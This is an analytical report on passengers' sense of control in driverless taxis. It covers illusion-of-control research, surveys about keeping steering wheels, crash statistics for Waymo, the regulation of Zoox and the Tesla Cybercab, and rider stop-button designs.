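People may also overrate what control does for them. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe her best-known experiment, in which 53 office workers entered a one-dollar lottery. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while those who had received one wanted $1.96. In another experiment, some people learned their ticket's three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the worse ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others.

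Later experiments cast doubt on the role of choice. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning a small lottery on a nine-point scale. Those who picked gave an average rating of 5.49, and those who received random numbers gave 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number. People did feel more likely to succeed when choosing improved their odds. In the few cases where choosers favoured an option that was no better than the rest, they had already favoured it before they chose.

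Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they see choice as only one of several things that can make people feel in control of chance. Langer also studied active involvement, which is closer to what a driver does. The findings of Klusowski and colleagues therefore suggest that picking a destination on a screen would give a taxi passenger little sense of control, but they are less informative about whether steering gives a driver that sense.

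Feeling in control can calm people even when they have no control. Clark and Wohl cite an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who believed they could reduce the gas by turning a dial reported less anxiety and fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing.

### Drivers and passengers on the same road

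Horswill and McKenna (1999) applied this to driving in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*. They showed 96 drivers video of a road filmed from the driver's position, and asked half to imagine driving the car and half to imagine being a passenger. Those who imagined driving preferred a speed 9.97 km/h above that of the video, while those who imagined being a passenger preferred 6.32 km/h above it. Nobody had real control, so the difference of about 3.7 km/h came from the imagined role alone.

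Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control may explain the difference. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they also measured following distance, overtaking and the gaps people would pull out into, and found no significant difference on any of these. With four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result almost one time in five. The participants who imagined driving may also have been reasoning sensibly, since a driver knows before a passenger does that the car is about to brake.

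In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) had 13 people drive a 180 km route on New Zealand roads and rate how unsafe they felt at 13 places, from 1 (completely at ease) to 10 (in immediate danger). Ten others rated the same places as passengers while a research assistant drove, and 14 rated them from video clips in a laboratory. Drivers gave the lowest ratings and video watchers the highest, a significant difference. The difference between drivers and passengers was not quite significant (p = 0.075).

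The groups differed mainly on straight roads with a clear view. On narrow, winding stretches, drivers felt about as unsafe as everyone else. If drivers simply trusted their skill to protect them, they should have felt safer on the difficult stretches too. However, the study was small, and drivers had held a licence for an average of 22.6 years, compared with 14.1 for passengers, so experience may explain some of the difference.

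Drivers may be calmer for good reason, because they can slow down when a road worries them, which lowers their actual risk. Starkey and Charlton think this is probably part of what happened, although they did not record speeds. Passengers could only hope that the research assistant would slow down. However, there is also weak evidence that drivers judged risk less accurately. Their ratings had the lowest correlation with official risk scores for the 13 places (0.28), while the video watchers' ratings had the highest (0.53). With so few places, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

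Mistaken confidence is clearer when people compare themselves with others. In a thesis on 307 drivers, Doğan found that they judged risk differently when they imagined driving than when they imagined being a passenger. They also rated their own risk of four kinds of crash as lower than an average driver's, which cannot be true of drivers in general. Drivers with a stronger illusion of control had been in more crashes.

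People may want to keep the steering wheel because they think they would drive better than the car, or because they want to be able to stop if they feel ill or the car is heading into floodwater. The first belief may be wrong, and crash data could show it. The second reason is reasonable, and crash data would not remove it. Researchers could separate the two by telling respondents that people who take over from the system crash more often than the system does, then asking again whether they want a wheel. Those who changed their minds would have wanted it for safety, and the rest for something else.

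### Surveys about keeping the steering wheel

*Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015), sponsored by the University of Michigan's Sustainable Worldwide Transportation programme, reports an online survey of 505 licensed US drivers. Of these, 96.2 percent wanted a completely self-driving car to have a steering wheel and pedals, according to Digital Trends' *Consumers concerned about self-driving cars, study finds*. Fortune (2015) reports that the figure also covered "equivalent controls", so it may include people who would have accepted a joystick. When the same researchers put identical questions to 618 drivers in 2016, about 95 percent wanted a wheel and pedals available to take control "when desired" (University of Michigan, *Vehicle automation*).

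Respondents could agree to this without giving up legroom or paying more for the steering wheel, and most were answering about a car they would not have picked. Only 15.6 percent of the 2015 group preferred complete self-driving to partial automation or none. Sixty-eight percent were moderately or very concerned about riding in a completely self-driving car, compared with 49 percent for a partially self-driving one.

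Volvo's own survey found something similar at about the same time. Digital Trends' *Volvo study says people want to maintain control of driverless cars* reports that 92 percent of consumers wanted a steering wheel in a driverless car. A Volvo manager said people had told the company that "they need to feel in control", and that a wheel was necessary until that changed. Volvo sells cars with steering wheels, so it had some reason to welcome the result. The manager was talking about feeling in control, and he did not say that a wheel would make passengers safer.

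In a 2022 survey by Asahi Kasei, a Japanese company that makes materials for car interiors, a large proportion of car users in Germany, the US and China wanted a steering wheel and brake pedal for optional manual control, as did half of those in Japan. In December 2024, Asahi Kasei and the German research firm SKOPOS surveyed 4,158 car users in the same four countries. DBusiness' *Survey* reports that most did not consider a retractable wheel and pedals valuable, and presents this as confirmation of the earlier result. The result could equally mean that people want a fixed wheel, or that they care less about a wheel when thinking about the cabin as a whole. Half said they valued a silent cabin most in the interior of a self-driving car.

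Another answer from the December 2024 survey is more relevant to fear. Two out of three respondents in Germany, the US and China said they would still watch the traffic while the car drove itself, even though it would not need their supervision.

People in small studies give fuller reasons. In *Rethinking the road ahead*, Miskolczi, Kökény and Jászberényi held five focus groups with 25 Hungarians aged 16 to 25, who repeatedly said that passengers should be able to override the car. One wanted to be able to switch to manual at any time because of viruses and hackers, a worry about losing control to another person as much as to a machine. However, 11 of the 25 had no driving licence, so they could not legally have taken over the driving. In *Towards the acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Mihov, Pathak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 UK professionals and also found that loss of control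 affected people's willingness to accept the cars, but 18 of the 21 named safety and security among their first concerns.

### Taking the wheel out of the picture

*Will passengers trust driverless vehicles* (Schaefer and Straub, 2016) examines whether passengers will trust a car without a steering wheel or pedals. In *Exploring the Effects of Interior Design Elements on the Uncertainty of Passengers*, Franssen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed 113 people photographs of the inside of a fully automated car, edited to vary the cabin. For each picture, people rated how uncertain they felt, from 0 to 10.

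| Change to the cabin | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (first showing) | 3.66 |
| No information tablet | 4.03 |
| Purple fabric | 4.96 |
| No steering wheel | 5.36 |
| No steering wheel or tablet | 5.61 |
| Tinted windows | 6.54 |
| No view out of the windows | 7.31 |

Removing the steering wheel raised uncertainty by 1.7 points. Purple fabric, which has no bearing on control, raised it by 1.3 points. Much of the unease about a missing wheel may therefore come from how strange the cabin looks. Blocking the view raised uncertainty more than twice as much as removing the wheel, so the participants seem to have cared more about seeing what the car was doing than about being able to change it.

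Some participants instead felt uncertain because there was a steering wheel. They wondered why a car that could drive itself would need one. They took the wheel as a sign that the car might need help, so leaving it out could be reassuring.

Participants, mostly young people in the Netherlands, gave their ratings in response to pictures, and Franssen and colleagues note that a real car might produce different feelings. A passenger travelling at 100 km/h could feel the lack of a brake pedal much more strongly than someone looking at a picture on a phone.

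### How ease and lost control can both be at work

If easy use lowers perceived risk and lost control raises it, a car with no controls should have both effects, and both appeared in the focus groups. A 16-year-old without a licence said that using such a car would be "simple for sure", but immediately worried that it would make people's brains more addicted to technology. Others liked being free of the work of driving but feared losing the skill.

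The acceptance surveys seem to show only the reassuring effect, since people who expected an automated car to be easy to use also saw less risk in it. But each survey described the same car to all its respondents, such as a Level 5 vehicle in the Hungarian survey. If losing control made that car seem riskier to everyone by about the same amount, it would have raised the average risk rating without changing the correlations, which only reflect differences between people. So lost control could make people more nervous on average, even if those who expected an easy ride were less nervous than the rest.

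To check this, a survey would need to describe the same car with a steering wheel to some people and without one to others, then ask everyone about ease and risk. Franssen and colleagues ran a similar study using pictures, but they asked about uncertainty, not ease or the chance of a crash.

People's views of self-driving cars also vary with their feelings about ordinary driving. In *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019), a study of 1,484 people, those with more negative feelings about driving saw both more risk and more benefit in self-driving cars. Someone who finds motorways frightening, for example, may be glad to hand over control and still be afraid of riding without it.

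### What a first ride changes

Most of these people had never been in a driverless vehicle. In *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, 30 people in Guangzhou took their first ride in a driverless taxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai in late 2023. They sat in the back for about 40 minutes while the car drove 15 km through city streets with nobody at the wheel. Before and after the ride, they answered six questions about trust, including whether they felt safe and whether they could do other things without watching the traffic. Their average trust score rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and the true rise was probably between 0.34 and 1.13.

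The riders had no more control at the end of the trip than at the beginning, so gaining control cannot explain the rise in trust. Familiarity is the more likely reason. Having a driving licence also made no detectable difference to trust, although people who are used to driving should miss control most. With only 20 drivers and 10 non-drivers, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

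Several things may have made the ride unusually reassuring. Two experimenters were in the car, one in the front passenger seat, and nothing went wrong on any of the trips. The participants were aged 18 to 36 and had volunteered to ride. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without riding. Wang and colleagues point out that a failure on the road, or riding alone, might change the result.

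Exposure to automated vehicles may reduce fear even in people who don't ride in them. Khan (2022), in *A Multiple-Case Study Exploring Risk Perceptions and Social Acceptability of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 1,442 residents of Hiroshima in March 2017 and 1,035 in March 2020. Between the surveys, the city hosted two well-publicised demonstrations that combined automated buses with its tram system. Perceived risk fell significantly over the three years, especially dread and unfamiliarity, the two dimensions that Slovic described.

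Other things could have changed people's minds over those three years, and the study had no comparison city without demonstrations. The second survey also came before an automated shuttle hit an athlete at the Tokyo Paralympics in 2021. Even so, dread fell without the people of Hiroshima gaining any control over the vehicles, so part of what they dreaded in 2017 was apparently the unknown.

Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* describes Kathryn Robinson-Tay and Wei Peng's survey of 323 US adults. People who knew more about autonomous vehicles did not see less risk in them unless they also trusted them more. Wanting to try one was indirectly linked to lower perceived risk. Peng suggested that people want to control the things they use by touch, so a car they don't need to touch may feel unsafe. That would explain why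 people want a steering wheel, but it was Peng's interpretation, and the survey's main findings concern knowledge and trust.

### How far the fear should fall

A few uneventful rides are poor evidence of how dangerous a driverless taxi service is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one service has an injury crash every 150,000 km and another has one every 1.5 million km. Someone who takes 100 trips of 15 km has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no such crash with the first service and a 99.9 percent chance with the second. Riders of the two services would therefore probably feel about equally safe. If their level of fear matched the risk of the safer service, riders of the other would be underestimating their risk tenfold.

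Passengers learn from riding how an automated car handles ordinary traffic, which is what most of their worry was about. If the car brakes hard for shadows or stops in the middle of a junction, they notice within a few trips and are right to trust it less. But riding cannot teach them about the rare failures that cause serious injuries.

These studies also cannot show whether people's fear was too high to begin with, because, like the acceptance surveys, they did not measure actual risk. A nervous first-time rider might be overestimating the danger of a very safe taxi or judging the danger of an unsafe one fairly accurately. Operators gain from removing the fear in either case. Wang and colleagues, who had help from Pony.ai with their experiment, suggest that companies offer free or discounted first rides.

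Too little fear is less dangerous for a passenger than for a supervising driver, who may have to steer at any moment. An accurate sense of risk would still help passengers decide whether to wear a seat belt and whether to keep using an operator whose cars crash more than others. To make these decisions well, they would need each operator's crash rate over many millions of kilometres, but Robinson-Tay and Peng's findings suggest that the figures would change few minds unless people trusted whoever published them.

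## What removing the steering wheel and pedals changes when the car fails

The fear of riding without controls is about losing the feeling of control. Actual control is the ability to change what the vehicle does when something goes wrong, and riders in driverless taxis have very little of it even when there is a steering wheel, because operators forbid them to use it. Removing the wheel mostly affects other people, such as road crews and police officers who need to move a stopped car.

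### From a fault to a stopped car

A Level 4 system has to detect and handle its own failures. The problem may be a broken part, such as a dead camera, or conditions the engineers did not design for, such as snow. The software then brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which can take several forms under SAE International's definition. A car that has lost one of its many cameras may drive back to its depot, while one with failing brakes may have to stop in its lane. Because nobody on board will take over, engineers duplicate the most important parts. Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service, gives its cars a second computer and backup steering and braking.

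A stopped car can still be in danger. On a city street, a car that halts in its lane mostly holds up traffic. On a motorway it becomes a stationary object in a fast lane, like the Honda in San Antonio that the Ford hit while driving with its hands-free system on. Part of the risk to a driverless car that stops is therefore that people supervising automated systems in other cars may not be paying attention.

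The next step often involves a person at an operations centre. Waymo calls on such people when its software cannot determine how to proceed. They look at the camera images and answer a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggest a path, while the software continues to steer and brake. Remote driving, in which the distant person steers, is much more sensitive to network delays, because a car at 30 mph covers about 7 metres in half a second. NHTSA's crash database does not distinguish between remote assistance and remote driving (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), so researchers cannot use it to tell which was in use before a crash.

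Remote help can run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first, and that the blackout caused a spike in these requests. In a hypothetical case, 40 people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 80 a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 arrive every minute and the queue grows by 120 a minute. Human drivers don't have this problem because each can decide separately.

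### A wheel that riders must not touch

Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguars with a working steering wheel and pedals, but riders may sit in any seat except the driver's. A person in the back has no more actual control than a person in one of Amazon's Zoox vehicles, which have four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel.

A stuck car is easier to move if it has a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo's staff can drive one of its cars away, and so can a police officer with Waymo's permission. According to press reports, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance after a shooting in Austin in March 2026. If a car has no controls, the officer needs a tow truck or the company has to move the car remotely. A steering wheel also makes testing easier. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways in November 2026, the company kept testing there with trained specialists behind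 the wheel. A manufacturer whose cars have no wheel would need to attach temporary controls to do the same.

Since July 2026, a California law has tried to give officers some control without a wheel. Each driverless car must have a voice link that lets an officer beside it talk to the operator's remote staff, who must be able to move or immobilise the car. Emergency services can also tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to redirect its cars. The officer therefore depends on the network and on someone answering promptly, which is what failed in the San Francisco blackout.

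### Why Google took the controls out

The best-known argument for removing the steering wheel comes from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. In the autumn of 2012, Google lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees outside the project. The employees promised to watch the road constantly and knew that cameras were filming them. Even so, one turned round at 65 mph to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone, according to Google's monthly report for October 2015. Google decided that it could not rely on people to supervise the car and set out to build one that needed no supervision.

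The prototype that Google showed in May 2014 had two seats, a top speed of 25 mph and no steering wheel or pedals. Google added removable controls for its test drivers when it began testing the car on public roads in 2015, because California's rules required a person who could take over. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a prototype without those controls.

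The 2012 test is anecdotal evidence about Google's own staff. The test had no comparison group, and Google gave no figures for how often people looked away. But the Volvo trials and the IIHS study of Tesla drivers later found the same thing under better conditions.

The test is a good reason not to make a person responsible for supervising the car, but it doesn't by itself justify Google's decision to remove the steering wheel. A car can keep the wheel without requiring anyone to supervise. Waymo took this approach in 2017, when it retired the prototype and moved to mass-produced vehicles that already had steering wheels.

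Removing the wheel also prevents a panicked passenger from grabbing it and causing a crash that the car would have avoided. It lets engineers arrange the seats as they like, and means they can't rely on an unprepared person to take over in a difficult situation. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told CNBC that for a vehicle no human will ever drive, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026).

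### Failures that the car does not detect

Safe stopping starts with detecting a problem. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, it detects no fault, and nothing triggers a response or a request for help.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally the safer way to stop, but here it added to her injuries. A person in the driver's seat would probably have felt the impact and kept the car still until they knew what they had hit. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month and never resumed it.

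Detection was also in question when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars in San Francisco that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the vehicles behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

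The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and covers both driverless rides and driverless testing. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

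The repetition is more worrying than any single event. Waymo had already paused freeway rides after its cars drove into freeway work zones on 18 May. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, and later in the year it resumed the service. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV ordered the new restriction after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". In this case, at least, the first correction did not fix the problem, although supporters of driverless cars often argue that a company can correct a mistake once for the whole fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. To resume freeway service, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

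It is unclear how much a steering wheel would have helped a rider in one of those cars. A rider in the driver's seat who noticed the cones in time could have steered out. A rider in the back could only have asked for a stop, which might have left the car inside the work zone or in a live lane. A wheel would not have helped the highway patrol officer either, because the car was moving.

Automated vehicles may also miss mechanical faults. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious Waymo crashes from a recent period and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a road wheel came off. A human driver might have felt the loose wheel beforehand, though many would have ignored it.

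### Riders who cannot stop the car or leave

Mike Johns was on his way to an airport in Arizona when his Waymo began circling a car park. He filmed himself telling a Waymo agent on the phone that he was buckled in and could not get out. The agent could not control the car either. Waymo later said that the loop had delayed him by about five minutes and that the company had since changed the software.

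Nobody was hurt, and the car was moving slowly. The case, which became public in January 2025, shows the difference between three kinds of control that people often confuse. Johns could choose where to go and could talk to a human, but he apparently could not make the car stop. The steering wheel in front of the empty driver's seat was no use to him. A device made for stopping the car, such as a stop button, could have helped, provided he knew about it and it worked.

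In another incident, in San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car waited because it will not drive at a person. She was safer in the locked car than on the pavement, but she could not reverse away, as a taxi driver might have done. Crash statistics don't include either of these rides.

### What 271 million miles can show

The evidence on injury crashes is much better, and it favours the driverless car. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's was 82 percent lower, a difference of 841 crashes over that distance. Serious-injury crashes were 95 percent rarer, which implies about 3 instead of the 58 expected with human drivers. Waymo cars were in 2 injury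 crashes that involved no other vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, against 72 expected. That matters here because such crashes include those in which a car drives off the road.

The crash figure for human drivers depends on several choices by Waymo's researchers. They raised it to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. They excluded freeways. For Waymo, they counted only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so the count would leave out a driver who swerved to avoid one and hit a tree.

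Teoh and colleagues at IIHS read the crash reports that NHTSA requires from operators of driverless cars, for July 2021 to December 2024. They judged from each narrative whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met that standard, including 64 involving Waymo cars that had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers on the same kinds of road. It was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes.

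Putting the two sets of figures side by side shows how much the benchmark matters.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, by Waymo's count | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

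For San Francisco, the human rate in Waymo's analysis is about five times the rate Teoh and colleagues used. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the weighting towards dense districts, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than human drivers in every row, even against the lower human figure. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the human rate of 1.49 is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because Waymo counts injuries that police did not record, but Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower.

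The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which makes the figures look slightly better because there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues accept that this can count as a real benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it. They also note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A car that beats that average is not necessarily as safe as a sober, attentive driver, or "safe" in any absolute sense.

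The analyses have two gaps that matter for removing the controls. Both leave out freeways, where Waymo had problems in November, and they would not have counted the construction-zone incursions anyway because nobody crashed. Waymo's miles also come from a fleet with steering wheels, so they show that a taxi can operate without a driver or help from its riders, but not how a fleet would manage if road crews and police officers had no wheel to use.

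### Would riders do better with a wheel?

The same data allow a rough estimate of what riders lose when they cannot steer. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. In most of the rest, somebody else drove into it, and in 28 of the 64 it was stopped. The estimate assumes that riders with a working steering wheel could have prevented all ten crashes, or 16 percent, and that the same share applies to injury crashes.

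At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a Waymo has one about every 1.5 million miles. Preventing 16 percent of them would prevent one every 9.6 million miles, or one in roughly 1.9 million five-mile rides. A usable wheel would reduce injuries only if riders grabbing it caused fewer than one injury crash per 1.9 million rides. That seems unlikely, since taxi passengers include people who are drunk or have never driven. The estimate also generously assumes that riders would prevent all ten crashes, although about half of the cars were empty.

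Whether a steering wheel is worth having depends on how good the automated system is. If another company's cars caused injury crashes a hundred times as often as Waymo's, a wheel would be worth having as long as passengers caused harm by grabbing it in fewer than one ride in 19,000. Nobody outside the companies can calculate crash rates for Zoox and Tesla, the two US operators whose taxis have no steering wheel. US rules require operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the federal system as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require operators to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

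### Standards written for a human driver

US car makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They don't need government approval before selling it, though NHTSA can investigate afterwards. The standards date largely from decades when every car had a driver, and some of their requirements are hard to meet in a car without controls. The brake standard, for example, requires that the service brakes "be activated by means of a foot control." Other requirements cover mirrors, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

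NHTSA is changing these rules piece by piece. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without a steering wheel. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement, but only for vehicles designed to operate exclusively without a human driver, so Level 2 and Level 3 cars would keep the pedal. Morrison said in July that the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels. The brake proposal is one of eight rule changes NHTSA had begun over the previous year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The existing standards apply until the agency finishes those changes.

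Until the rules change, a company can ask for an exemption. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. Zoox first certified its own vehicle, and in 2022 NHTSA began to review that certification. The agency closed the review in 2025 and gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, the first for an American-built automated vehicle. Zoox then offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

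On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted the exemption Zoox needs to charge for rides, though Zoox still needs state and local approval. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles over two years. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon, which owns Zoox, hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year. That is more than the exemption allows, so the company also needs the permanent rule change.

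Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, complained that there "really was no data behind the promises". A new kind of vehicle cannot have a long safety record before it is allowed on the road, and a capped, temporary exemption is a reasonable way to build one. But Zoox had been carrying members of the public since 2025 and could have published its mileage from those rides. NHTSA could also have made publication a condition of letting the company expand. Morrison's defence was that robotaxis never drive drunk or distracted, but this is true of every driverless car, safe or unsafe, and does not provide the evidence Kurdock said was missing.

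### The Cybercab's certificate

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat electric car without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complied with every standard that applied to it. Zoox, by contrast, petitioned for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, said in 2025 that the company would fit a wheel and pedals if necessary, and photographers later photographed prototypes with both, according to Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*.

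Tesla began commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, the same day. Reports differ on the size of the launch. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) describes a deployment of about 1,000 cars. NHTSA's opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), lists an estimated 1,000 vehicles under investigation but says Tesla started with "a small number" of them.

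A week later NHTSA sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, described in Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*. NHTSA asked which standards Tesla had decided did not apply to the Cybercab and why, and how a car with no foot brake meets a rule that requires one. It also asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls, and whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify it. If so, removing the controls before passengers get in might violate the federal law that forbids companies to disable required safety equipment. NHTSA does not allege in the order that Tesla did this.

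Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that Tesla had replied, but that the public version of its answer is one sentence in which the company declares the whole file confidential business information. NHTSA had announced no conclusion by then.

The audit is about the law, so its outcome will reveal little about how the car behaves in a failure. Tesla could lose because it misread a brake standard, even if its cars drive well, and a win would not show that they do. Riders would learn more from the Cybercab's mileage, its crashes and an account of what happens when its software can no longer drive the car.

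### Germany's answer

German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The manufacturer must first get the vehicle approved by a federal authority, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who may be far from the vehicle and does not have to watch it constantly, but who must be able to switch the system off and authorise manoeuvres it proposes. When the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the people inside and take whatever steps are needed to protect traffic.

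That last duty addresses the position Johns was in by making a particular person responsible for a stranded passenger. It would have helped him less than it seems, because his car had not stopped and its software had not detected a failure.

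## Designs that leave the occupant some control

German law makes someone outside the car responsible for a stranded passenger. Engineers have also proposed ways to give the occupant some control in cars that do most or all of the driving. The table lists five of these designs, from the least control to the most, and the controls available to riders in two driverless taxis in late 2026.

| Design | What the occupant decides | Waymo taxi | Tesla Cybercab |
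|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pull-over button | Whether the trip goes on | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of route and driving style | Where to go and how briskly | Destination and stops only | Destination only |
| Manoeuvre commands | The next turn or lane change | No | No |
| Haptic shared control | The steering, jointly with the car | No | No |
| Folding steering wheel | All of the driving, once the wheel is out | No (fixed wheel, off-limits) | No |

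Buttons and route choices suit passengers, while shared steering suits supervising drivers because steering along with the car the whole time is a driver's job.

### A button that stops the car

According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a rider who wants to end a trip early can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe spot and stops there, unless the rider cancels the request first. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that the ride also stops if anyone touches the steering wheel, which is forbidden, or sits in the driver's seat.

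Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes three ways for a rider to stop the car. The rider can touch "Pull Over" on the screen, make the same request in the app, or press a button marked STOP between the ceiling lights, which also ends the ride and calls support. The STOP button makes the car pull over when it can do so safely, rather than brake at once. This may take longer on a motorway. If a car travelling at 100 km/h took 20 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, it would cover about 560 metres in that time.

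The door lever is the closest control to an emergency stop. A rider who is in imminent danger, or whose car has not responded to a request to pull over, can pull the lever all the way up. This releases the door and makes the car stop in its lane, though at motorway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a crash. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) adds that the car should also park itself if a passenger's seat belt comes undone. Wearing a belt is the main way passengers can protect themselves.

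Pulling over relies on the same software that may have caused the problem. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco misread a collision and then worsened a pedestrian's injuries by trying to pull over. Stopping in the lane requires less of the software but leaves the car standing in traffic. Tesla gave the employees in the passenger seats of its early Austin robotaxis a button for this. Teslarati describes one of them pressing "Stop in Lane" when the car seemed to have trouble with a UPS truck parking ahead of it. The Cybercab guide lists no such button for riders.

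*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting takes time and effort, so they let a process continue even when they have doubts about it. It proposes an "intervention button" that interrupts the automation for a set time, after which the automation resumes. Waymo's request is a little closer to this, since the rider can cancel it. The Cybercab's STOP button ends the ride, so a rider who is only slightly worried has a good reason not to press it.

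A stop button doesn't help a rider who is afraid of people outside the car. The woman whom two men pestered in San Francisco needed a way to make the car leave. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo says a rider's options in such cases include calling 911 through the app, talking to support and changing the destination. Waymo also tells riders that the car may stay where it is until the police arrive.

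### Where to go and how to drive there

Riders of both taxis can change their destination during a trip, and the car plans a new route. Neither company lists a setting for driving style among its robotaxi features, although Tesla lets supervising drivers choose between calmer and faster profiles. Matt Yurdana, a designer at Intel, wrote in an opinion piece for WardsAuto that potential users often told his team they wanted an automated car to drive as they do. He thought an occupant should be a "passenger with control", who can choose the route and where to pull over.

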